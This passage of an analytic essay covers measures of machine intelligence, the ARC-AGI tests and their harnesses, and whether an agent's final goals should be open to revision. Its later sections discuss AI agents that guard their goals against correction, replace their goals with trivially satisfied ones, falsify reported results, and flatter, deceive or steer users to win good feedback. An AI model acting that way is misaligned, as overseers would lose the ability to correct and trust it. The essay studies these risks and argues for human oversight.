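The environment supplies the reward, so the agent's goal stays fixed while its task varies, as with the dog that works for treats. The formula therefore measures how well an agent adapts its means of reaching that goal. Legg and Hutter add that the agent must not control its own reward, or it could give itself the maximum. They compare reward to the pain of touching something hot, which people can't easily turn off without drugs.

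A program that performs well but no longer learns can get a high score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. They describe an agent as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and produces the next action, and the score does not depend on whether anything inside the agent changes.

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can work out K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language. In another language, the two simpler environments in the example might swap complexities. The specialist's score would then fall to 0.25, below even the weaker all-rounder's, which would still be 0.44. Legg and Hutter expect the choice of language to matter little for highly intelligent machines, but it could change the ranking of simple ones.

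### How efficiently a system gains skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that performance is a poor guide to intelligence because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He proposes measuring how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into new skill. For a single task, his formula is roughly:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

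Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before learning. Experience, measured on the same scale, is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and is high if the system needs a solution very different from both what it started with and the simplest program that would have performed perfectly in training. In CoinRun, for example, "go right" worked in training, so moving the coin makes generalisation harder.

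Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.1 and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1), or 2.5. The second needs experience of 0.4 and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4), or 1. On this measure, the first system is two and a half times as intelligent as the second, even though they now perform the task equally well.

Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system, which learns, from a "skill program", which is a frozen version of what the system has learned. A method for training networks to play games is an intelligent system, and a finished network that plays one game is a skill program. Chollet would not count the finished network's skill as intelligence, because the network no longer learns. A system that could do a task from the start would also score poorly, because it would need almost no generalisation to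 do the task.

*On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. The frozen program supports that doubt because it can still solve hard problems. But Chollet wanted a target that would steer research towards more flexible machines, and he doesn't claim to have found the one true definition of intelligence.

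### Two proposals from 2026

In *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, Djordjevic (2026) scores performance and learning separately. Adaptive reach is a system's average chance of achieving its goal, or of staying viable, across a chosen range of environments. Acquisition efficiency is the amount of useful information it gains for the energy it uses. A trained system that has stopped learning has an acquisition efficiency of zero, but it can still have a high reach, so Djordjevic does not conclude that it has zero intelligence.

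Djordjevic illustrates this with three small agents. Each observes two bits, one that determines the right action and one that is irrelevant. One agent learns the rule, another memorises the right action for all four combinations, and a third stores only the irrelevant bit. The rule learner and the memoriser are both always right in training. But across 1,000 environments with different numbers of irrelevant bits, the rule learner has a reach of 1.00, the memoriser 0.54, and the agent that stored the irrelevant bit zero.

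Despite its name, adaptive reach doesn't measure learning, because a system with a suitable built-in response for every environment in the range would have a reach of 1. The score also depends on who chooses the range and what counts as success, which Djordjevic accepts as unavoidable.

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, focuses on how much people have to do to make a system work. A hyperparameter is a setting that people choose instead of leaving it to training, such as how much a network changes after each error. By Kriuk's definition, a system has artificial adaptive intelligence to the extent that it performs competitively on a wide variety of tasks without hyperparameters. Kriuk acknowledges that no existing system fully meets this standard.

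Kriuk also distinguishes between covering many tasks, adapting to a new task without human help, and changing one's own structure to suit a problem. Large language models cover an enormous range of tasks. They adapt less well without help, since people still choose their prompts and training settings, and they hardly change their structure. A model with 70 billion parameters remains the same kind of network even if a simple decision tree would suit the problem better.

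Kriuk's proposal fits Kirsh's point that if a designer has to add a layer before a can-collecting robot can pick up cups, the designer has done the adapting. But a designer could also remove a setting by fixing its value in the code, which would not make the system more adaptable. It is also unclear why an intelligent system would need to change its own structure. A doctor can use a decision tree even though her brain isn't structured like one, and a language model can write a program that builds a decision tree.

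### Puzzles and games without instructions

Along with his measure, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. The puzzles require only ideas that Chollet considers innate in humans, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

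*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how machines improved. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and by 2024 the best score in the foundation's contest was 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with rules that have several steps and take people about 300 seconds to work out instead of 30. The winning entry that year scored 24%. In December 2026 the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

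ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, uses small games instead of puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to find out by trying things. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. When it says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person could finish them all.

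The score depends on how many actions the AI takes. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a fairly efficient human needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes four times as many gets about 6%. An AI can therefore finish many levels and still have a low score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the previous contest, treats this kind of efficiency as a measure of learning efficiency.

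Scores rose quickly during 2026:

| Month | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | Not reported |

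Faisal gives a slightly higher figure for Fable 5.2 in December, 81.2%.

The early failures were often failures to adapt. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's analysis of 160 attempts by two models that scored under 1% in spring 2026. The models often mistook a new game for an old one, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions following the wrong rules. They also identified what single actions did without working out how the game worked as a whole. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by the sixth step that one key turned a bucket and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the bucket before pouring.

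ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The model wrote down each game's rules in its own shorthand as it discovered them, and used them to plan its moves.

### Why the setup matters

A model plays the game through software called a harness, which shows it each new frame and sends its moves to the game. The harness also determines what earlier information the model can use. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects. The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses older material when the record gets too long. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one.

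A chess player who lost her memory after every move would have to rely on her notes. She might play well if the notes were good, but she would have to work out some things again and would miss others. Her results would show how well she plays under that handicap, which could be much worse than how she plays with her memory intact.

Constantin (2026) attributes the higher score to the harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The adapted harness does explain the difference between the scores, but it let the model use its own earlier reasoning rather than solving the games for it. In July, OpenAI reported a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 7.8% to 38.3%. Chollet responded that general settings available to every customer are fair, but harnesses that contain knowledge about the test are not (quoted in The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

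The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports an experiment with a harness that researchers at Duke University built while working with three of the public games. On a variant of another game, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On yet another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. A harness built on a person's ideas about some of the games can do very well where those ideas apply, but then the person has done part of the adapting.

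The standard setup is still useful for comparing models under the same conditions. The adapted setup is more informative about what a system can adapt to, because people who use these models can also let them keep their reasoning.

### Weights, context and outside memory

Both harnesses ran the same model, so the 37-point difference came from what the model could remember. A machine can store what it learns in at least three places: its weights, its context (the text and images it is processing during a task), and outside memory, such as a file that it writes and reads again later.

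Some ARC systems change their weights during the test. Test-time training, the technique behind the 53.5% score in 2024, briefly trains the network on a puzzle's examples before it answers. A model with fixed weights can instead adapt within its context, as Astra does when it records the rules of a game and plays by them.

A robotics test by the firm Artificial Analysis let language models use external memory. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, each model had five practice runs per task with a simulated humanoid robot and could save instructions for itself before facing changed rooms and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. But saved instructions help only if the system can carry them out. Grasping was a persistent problem, and none of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine.

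A model with fixed weights can pass Romanes's test of learning from experience. Astra, for example, changes how it plays the later levels of a game based on what it discovers on the first. If its makers then clear its context, it will have to learn the game again. Saving notes to outside memory avoids this if the model later finds the right notes and they are still correct.

Whether the model also adapts in Wang's sense depends on whether its context counts as part of the system, since its weights stay fixed and only its context changes. Wang's own program, NARS, is a reason to count the context, because NARS revises its beliefs but not its rules of inference. If that is adaptation, it is hard to deny that a model adapts when it revises its written account of a game.

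A model in an unfamiliar game has to work out an answer, whereas Block's lookup table, which also takes account of earlier remarks without changing, has its answers ready-made. Chollet's framework allows for working out an answer in this way, because he treats a real-world test as part of the period in which a system is still learning.

The three places have different strengths. Changing the weights can give a system abilities that a note can't, but the system may forget old abilities or lose plasticity. Changing the context is quick and leaves old abilities intact, but context has limited room, and condensing it can remove a detail that matters later. A system that uses all three can respond to a blocked path at once, save a note about it for later, and gradually get better at finding paths.

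### Changes that the tests leave out

A high score on a test of adaptability may come from preparation for that test. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data. The model solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2. It can't do the many other things a large language model can.

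Large models may also have been prepared for the test. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on ARC puzzles, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number, although it hadn't been told which colour each number stood for. It had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training. Developers can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, leaving it little to work out during the test. Chollet warned in 2019 that a test like his is unsuitable for systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes.

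The foundation keeps most of the ARC-AGI-3 games private and makes them different from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder but doesn't rule it out. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's results on ARC-AGI-3 with its results on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. The model improved much less over its predecessor on Witness. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This fits the idea that it had learned a good deal about the type of game, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic trained it for the test.

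Even when a system has not been specially prepared for a test, the test covers only some of the changes the system might meet. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model's ARC results impressive but says the key question is how robustly it can model new situations. A game can also have a more definite goal than a person's request. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. This is one writer's judgement, but it suggests that working out the goal of a game and working out what a person wants can be separate skills.

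ARC-AGI-3 is also better evidence of how well a system learns a new environment than of how well it copes when a familiar one changes, because later levels build on what the player has already learned. A system that meets a rockfall on a familiar path must instead notice that an old rule has failed and give it up. Researchers could add games that reverse their rules halfway through, but developers could then prepare their systems for reversals. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this problem by including every computable environment, but nobody can calculate the resulting score.

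The tests also keep the final goal fixed. ARC-AGI-3 gives the model no description of what counts as winning, but the standard prompt states that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win. A model that decided winning was pointless and spent its turns making patterns would score close to zero, even if it had good reasons.

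## Whether final goals should be open to revision

A system's final goals are the ones it seeks for their own sake. Some philosophers think an intelligent system should be able to question these goals, as people sometimes do when they ask whether what they want is worth wanting. A model would be doing this if it decided that an ARC-AGI-3 game wasn't worth winning. Other philosophers think intelligence is only the ability to find ways to get what a system already wants. Both sides accept that an intelligent system changes its subgoals all the time, so they disagree only about final goals.

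### Deliberating about ends

The philosopher John Dewey rejected the idea that people settle on an end and only then look for the means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he retold a comic story by the essayist Charles Lamb about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside. The owners scorch their fingers on the roasted pigs, put their fingers in their mouths and like the taste. From then on they build houses, shut pigs inside and burn the houses down.

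Dewey argued that pursuing an end regardless of the means is absurd because people judge an end partly by what it takes to achieve it. He saw an end as a provisional plan, which a person tests by acting on it and revises in light of the results.

But the owners presumably want houses as well as pork. Even if both goals stay fixed, ordinary reasoning about how to achieve them will lead the owners to build an oven. The story therefore shows that people have to weigh their final goals against one another, but not that they have to change any of them.

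The philosopher Henry Richardson made a stronger case in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Many ends are vague, and a person has to make them more specific before she can look for means to them. Suppose a teacher values both honesty and kindness for their own sake, and a pupil shows her a weak poem. She may decide that being kind to a pupil means helping him improve rather than flattering him. Her end is now more specific, and she reached it by asking which version of kindness best fitted the other things she cares about, not by treating kindness as a means to something else.

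A defender of fixed ends can reply that the teacher only discovered what she had wanted all along. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) suggests that people may often seem happy to let their final goals drift because they don't know precisely what those goals are. In that case, only their beliefs about the goals change. This is plausible when a person had a definite goal and was confused about it. But if the teacher's idea of kindness was too vague to cover the poem, there may be no fact about what she had wanted all along.

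### Finding problems as well as solving them

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object to definitions such as Legg and Hutter's that treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Defining a goal means defining a problem, so part of the work is already done when an agent starts with a goal. In their view, general intelligence begins earlier, when an agent forms or identifies the problems it will later solve. A baby, for example, learns to talk although nothing it says at first is clear.

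They consider giving an agent a "universal goal" that covers every possible goal, much as Legg and Hutter's measure covers every computable environment. They reject this as absurd, because any action that serves some goals works against others. For example, an agent can't both fill a valley with trees and clear the valley of them. An agent needs a particular point of view before it can act intelligently.

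This last step also supports the other side, because if an agent needs a definite goal to act intelligently, having one can't be a defect. Weinbaum and Veitas reply that goals may form gradually, including through contact with other agents whose goals are still forming. Two strangers who play music together may end up wanting to keep a band going, which neither wanted before. But this is a claim about where goals come from, and an agent's final goals could form this way early in its life and then stay the same.

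A fixed goal can also lead an agent to find its own problems. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) mentions a knowledge-seeking agent, which gets more reward for observations it had thought less probable. If it gave them a probability of 0.9, its reward is 0.1, and if it gave them 0.2, its reward is 0.8. Nobody has to give this agent problems, because it looks for whatever it can't predict. But it can't tell which problems are worth solving, and it could pursue random noise as much as an unexplained disease.

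### Goals that outlive their reasons

Wang thinks any intelligent system will acquire new final goals, whether or not it deliberates about them. His online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* distinguishes original goals, which come from evolution or a designer, from derived goals, which the system works out from its existing goals and beliefs. A robot that needs energy and believes a patch has berries will derive the goal of going to the patch. In Wang's program NARS, the derived goal becomes independent of the goal it came from.

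Wang gives two reasons for this design. A system with limited memory can't keep a complete record of which goals came from which. Keeping a derived goal while the original is inactive is also often useful, because other goals may need it or the original may return. A robot that forgot the berry patch whenever its battery was full would have to start again the next time the battery ran low.

However, a derived goal may lose its connection with the original one, or even interfere with it. Wang calls this goal alienation. It begins when a means becomes an end in itself, which the psychologist Gordon Allport called functional autonomy in 1937. Someone might take up running for her health, come to love it, and keep running on an injured knee. Wang also traces the enjoyment of art, music and games to this process, along with the motivation of scientists who care more about research than money or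 fame. He concludes that goal alienation can't be banned without banning intelligence too.

In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), Wang argues that designers can choose an AI system's original goals but can't guarantee that the goals it derives from them will be consistent with them. A system could restrict itself to derived goals that it could prove consistent with the original ones, but Wang thinks this would turn it back into a conventional program. He therefore considers a system's experience as important as its original goals in controlling what it does.

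This is good evidence that goals can change in an intelligent system, but it doesn't show that they should. The runner's goal drifted without her ever deciding that running mattered more than her health, whereas the teacher had a reason to change her idea of kindness. Wang's argument also depends on the system having limited knowledge and memory. A system that kept better track of why it wanted things would drift less, and it would be odd to call it less intelligent for that reason.

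### Reason as the servant of desire

The classic argument against revising final goals by reasoning comes from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Reason can discover facts, including what causes what, but in Hume's view no fact moves a person to act unless she already wants something.

Hume accepted that reasoning can remove a desire that rests on a mistake. If a man longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, he will stop longing for it once someone convinces him that it isn't. But he still wants to eat something delicious, so the desire he lost was for a means to that end. A follower of Hume would expect that whenever reasoning seems to revise an end, it has revised a means.

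Bostrom applies a similar idea to machines in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. An extremely intelligent AI could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis has some exceptions. For example, an unintelligent system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

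The thesis could hold even if Hume was mistaken and some beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, can move people to act without any prior desire. A highly intelligent machine might never form those beliefs, or it might have a desire strong enough to override them.

The answer depends largely on what "intelligence" includes. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence.

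Someone who thinks intelligence includes judging which ends are worth having will reject the orthogonality thesis, but their disagreement with Bostrom will be partly about what "intelligence" means. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* avoids some of this dispute by treating the thesis as a mainly empirical question about which motivations a system could have. On that reading, it is hard to see why a system whose final goal is to count grains of sand couldn't exist. It could invent new methods after every storm and recover from every lost count, so it would be highly adaptable in its means.

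### Why an agent might protect its goal

The orthogonality thesis implies that an intelligent agent could have a pointless goal, but not that it would keep that goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that it usually would. An agent chooses actions by how well their results serve its present goal, and changing that goal is one of the actions it may consider. If an agent that loves books let someone give it the goal of burning them, it would destroy what it now wants to protect, so it has a reason to refuse.

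*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot that wants to play chess. It would resist being made to want to play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. The robot protects its goal only in order to play more chess, so the argument doesn't require an instinct for survival or stability.

There are exceptions, in which an agent changes its goal because the change serves the goal it already has. Omohundro notes that an agent might delete part of a goal that takes up a lot of memory and is unlikely to matter. It might also adopt a desire for revenge and let others see it, to deter them from attacking. Bostrom suggests that an agent might come to value keeping its promises for their own sake, because others would then trust it enough to make deals. *Rational agents have universal drives* adds that a system facing destruction may accept new goals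 that preserve some of its old ones.

Parenthood is harder to explain in this way. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may still decide to have one, expecting that she will come to love it for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that she may already want to become a person who cares about someone else in this way, or to experience being a parent. But she may also think that parents understand something about children that she doesn't yet. In that case she is treating her present goals as possibly mistaken, which Omohundro's argument can't account for because it assumes that an agent judges every change by its present goals.

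The argument also assumes that the agent has a single, consistent utility function, which is economists' term for a rule that gives each outcome a number representing how much the agent wants it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the values of living things can't be reduced to one such function. The mechanisms behind them evolved at different times, work at different levels and respond to different situations. An animal with such values may have no single present goal by which to judge a change to its goals.

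Omohundro expects a capable AI to remove conflicts of this kind from itself. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, each time moving to a city she prefers but ending up no better off. An AI that noticed such a pattern in itself would have a reason to fix it, but it would have to change at least one of the three preferences, and the preferences themselves don't determine which one. It would need to find the change that best fit everything else it wanted, much as Richardson recommends. An agent with inconsistent goals may therefore have to revise some of them before it has a consistent goal to protect.

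### Judging by present or future goals

Everitt and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics and found that it holds for only some agents. They give the example of an AI that plays chess by typing its moves and gets a reward between 0 and 1, depending on whether its move was legal and whether anyone has just won. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its goal with one that gives every situation the maximum value.

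Suppose the AI is planning for its next ten games. If it keeps its goal, it will win six. If it uses the command, it will stop caring about chess and win only one, but all ten games will count as perfect under its new goal.

| Type of agent | How it judges the future | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have then | 6 | 10 | Replaces the goal |
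| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will play as before | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for how its play will change | 6 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (Everitt et al., 2016) proves that replacing the goal with one that any situation satisfies is always an optimal choice for a hedonistic agent, which judges future outcomes by whatever goal it will have then. An ignorant agent doesn't foresee how changing itself would affect its behaviour. It is indifferent to such changes, so it may change its goal or damage itself by accident. A realistic agent foresees the effects and judges them by its present goal, so it makes only changes that leave its future actions equally good by that goal. A chess-playing agent of this kind could make its code run faster, for example, as long as it still played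 as well. Of the three, only the realistic agent therefore has Omohundro's reason to protect its goal.

The proofs assume that the agent knows what each change would do. They also don't rule out other kinds of cheating. A realistic agent would refuse to change its goal, but might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

The hedonistic agent is fully open to revising its final goal, and this ruins it as a chess player. Being able to change goals is therefore not a sign of intelligence by itself. An agent also needs a good standard for choosing between goals.

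The realistic agent has the opposite weakness. Everitt and colleagues measure its performance by its original goal, and they acknowledge that it succeeds by that measure almost by definition. If the designers gave it the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct that goal. If they designed it to learn the right goal gradually, it may change itself to stop learning and so protect the goal it has so far.

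### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they must be sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to discuss people who stop wanting what they can't have. He called preferences that change in this way adaptive preferences. The fox avoids frustration, but it resembles the hedonistic chess player because it has made its goal easier to satisfy without getting any grapes.

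Elster distinguished the fox's loss of desire, which happens without any decision, from character planning, in which a person deliberately shapes her desires to fit what is possible. A pianist who loses the use of a hand, for example, may decide to put her energy into teaching and gradually come to love it. Elster worried about changes like the fox's partly because people who have always lacked something may stop wanting it. Their contentment is then weak evidence that they are better off without it.

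Whether the fox has adapted or failed also depends on why it wanted the grapes. If it was hungry and looks for blackberries instead, it has changed its means. If it stops wanting food altogether, it has failed, because its body still needs energy. It is harder to judge a fox that had plenty of other food and wanted the taste of grapes for its own sake. Its needs don't settle whether it should keep wanting them. Giving them up spares it frustration, but it may then never notice if a vine grows low enough to reach.

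Psychologists have studied what happens when people give up goals that have become too difficult. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) combines 235 studies of goal adjustment and distinguishes between giving up a goal, taking up a new one, and being generally flexible about goals. The table gives the average correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1.

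| Type of adjustment | Correlation with distress | Correlation with well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Letting a goal go | −0.12 | −0.03, not clearly different from zero |
| Taking up a new goal | −0.21 | 0.26 |
| General flexibility | −0.27 | 0.33 |

People who let goals go were slightly less distressed but no happier. They also made slightly less progress towards their goals and had somewhat more physical and social difficulties. People who took up new goals were less distressed and had greater well-being, including a stronger sense of purpose. So someone who can't reach a goal would probably do better to find a new one than simply to give up the old one.

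These relationships are modest. A correlation of −0.12 accounts for about 1.4% of the differences in distress between people, and one of 0.26 for about 7% of the differences in well-being. Only about 36% of the studies were experiments or followed people over time. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since optimistic people were more likely to take up new goals. The main links between adjustment and outcomes remained when Riddell and colleagues considered only the experiments and long-term studies, but the researchers rated the overall evidence as low to moderate because of publication bias and large differences between studies.

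The studies also reveal little about final goals. Riddell and colleagues count finding another way to reach the same higher goal as one form of taking up a new goal. But a runner who injures her knee and starts swimming to stay fit has changed only her means. *Individual differences in goal adjustment* compares three theories of why people let goals go, and each explains it by a further purpose: keeping a continuous sense of self, keeping control over one's surroundings, or avoiding failure and saving resources for other things. On all three theories, people can have good reasons to abandon particular goals, but those reasons depend on deeper aims that can stay the same.

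### When a goal no longer makes sense

A medieval physician might have wanted to keep his patients' four humours in balance. If he learned that the body contains no such humours, he couldn't keep that goal. He could choose better means if he had cared about the humours only as a way to make people healthy, but if balancing them was his final goal, he would have to work out what, if anything, he should now want.

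de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its picture of what the world contains. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum theory that has no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer tell which situations satisfy its goal.

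De Blanc proposes translating the goal by matching the agent's old picture of the world to the new one. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end, but then discovers that the corridor has five places. A program looks for the best match by comparing what the agent would see in each place and where it would end up if it moved left or right. The program matches the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one. The new middle place has no exact counterpart, so the program divides it almost equally between the two old middle places. The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

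The corridor is an easy case because the new picture has almost the same structure as the old one. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for a large model of the world. The program found different matches depending on where its search started, and he reports the best of ten runs. A physician who gives up the humours has a much harder problem, since nothing in modern medicine behaves much like black bile.

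An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal refers only to its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when its theories change. But de Blanc points out that the agent may try to manipulate the signal, which is only a proxy for what its designers want to happen in the world.

An ontological crisis is the clearest case in which an agent has to revise a final goal. Omohundro's argument gives the agent a reason to keep the goal but doesn't determine what keeping it would mean under the new theory, so the agent has to choose an interpretation, as the teacher did with kindness. The revision can still be conservative, since the agent is trying to preserve as much of the old goal as it can.

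### When a proxy no longer meets a need

A misleading proxy causes the opposite problem, because the goal still makes sense and the agent can still achieve it. If the berry-eating animal seeks sweetness for its own sake, it can fully achieve that goal by eating the fruit that has no calories and still starve.

The animal might not have to revise its goal if it could see far enough ahead. If it understood the danger, it would eat nourishing food to stay alive and enjoy more sweetness later, so its fixed goal would give it a reason to meet its need for energy.

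This solution fails if the harm affects nothing the animal wants. Suppose the fruit left the animal healthy but infertile. An animal that cared only about sweetness would have no reason to avoid the fruit, however well it understood the effect.

A machine with the wrong goal can likewise have no reason of its own to change it, in which case any correction has to come from outside. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin were doing well by the goal they had learned, and only their designers had a reason to object.

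### Who should revise the goals

The AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed one way to correct an agent's goals in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They want agents to learn mainly from acting in the world, with rewards based on measurable results. In one example, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a user who wants to learn Spanish could have an agent whose reward depends on her exam results. The system would also adjust the reward based on how satisfied she said she was. If exam practice was making her miserable, for example, the reward could give more weight to conversation.

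The agent would therefore pursue measurable results from day to day, while the user's feedback gradually changed which results counted. Silver and Sutton argue that a little feedback could guide a large amount of learning this way. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* notes that such agents could be harder to control than conventional software. But it reports that Silver and Sutton think continuous interaction may make the agents safer, because the agents could learn to recognise unintended consequences and adjust.

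Byrnes replies that this leaves the main problem unsolved. An agent that seeks good feedback has a reason to help the user, but also to influence her feedback in other ways, such as by flattering or deceiving her. The more capable it becomes, the more ways it has to do this, so the user is trying to correct an agent that can affect her judgement.

The results of Everitt and colleagues suggest that an agent may also have a reason to interfere with the user's corrections. If it judges the future by its current reward function, it has a reason to stop the user from changing that function. If it judges the future by whatever reward function it will have later, it has a reason to steer the user towards one that is easy to satisfy.

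People don't always pursue rewards in this way. A commenter on Byrnes's post gives the example of a captured revolutionary who chooses to die under torture rather than reveal a secret. The commenter suggests that evolution gave people a capacity to care about the state of the world itself, and that social pressure and other experiences partly determine what they care about. If so, some combination of learning methods can produce goals that rewards don't easily corrupt. But the revolutionary would probably resist correction just as firmly, even if his cause were bad.

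The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 asks Claude to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development, generally even over its other ethical values. Anthropic's reason is that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values, possibly without knowing it. Claude can disagree with the people overseeing it and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not deceive them or sabotage their attempts to correct it.

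An agent with flawed values can't correct them just by thinking harder, because it may use the same values to check them. Human oversight provides a separate check, much as the resetting loop in Ashby's homeostat responded to failure without relying on the settings that had caused it. But the agent has to value oversight enough not to resist it. If that commitment stayed relatively fixed, people could revise the agent's other goals.

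Human overseers can also make mistakes. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having flawed values, and overseers would correct 80% of flawed models but spoil 2% of good ones. Oversight would then lower the chance of ending up with a flawed model from 10% to 3.8%. Of that 3.8%, 2 percentage points come from flaws the overseers miss and 1.8 from good models they spoil.

If the model's initial chance of being flawed were only 1%, oversight would raise the risk to about 2.2%. With these numbers, oversight reduces the risk only if the initial chance is above about 2.4%. This is a reason to rely less on oversight as models become more trustworthy, which fits Anthropic's decision to prioritize it only for the current period. But people would need good evidence that the chance had fallen that far. A model's own confidence in its values would not be enough, because a model with flawed values could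 be just as confident.
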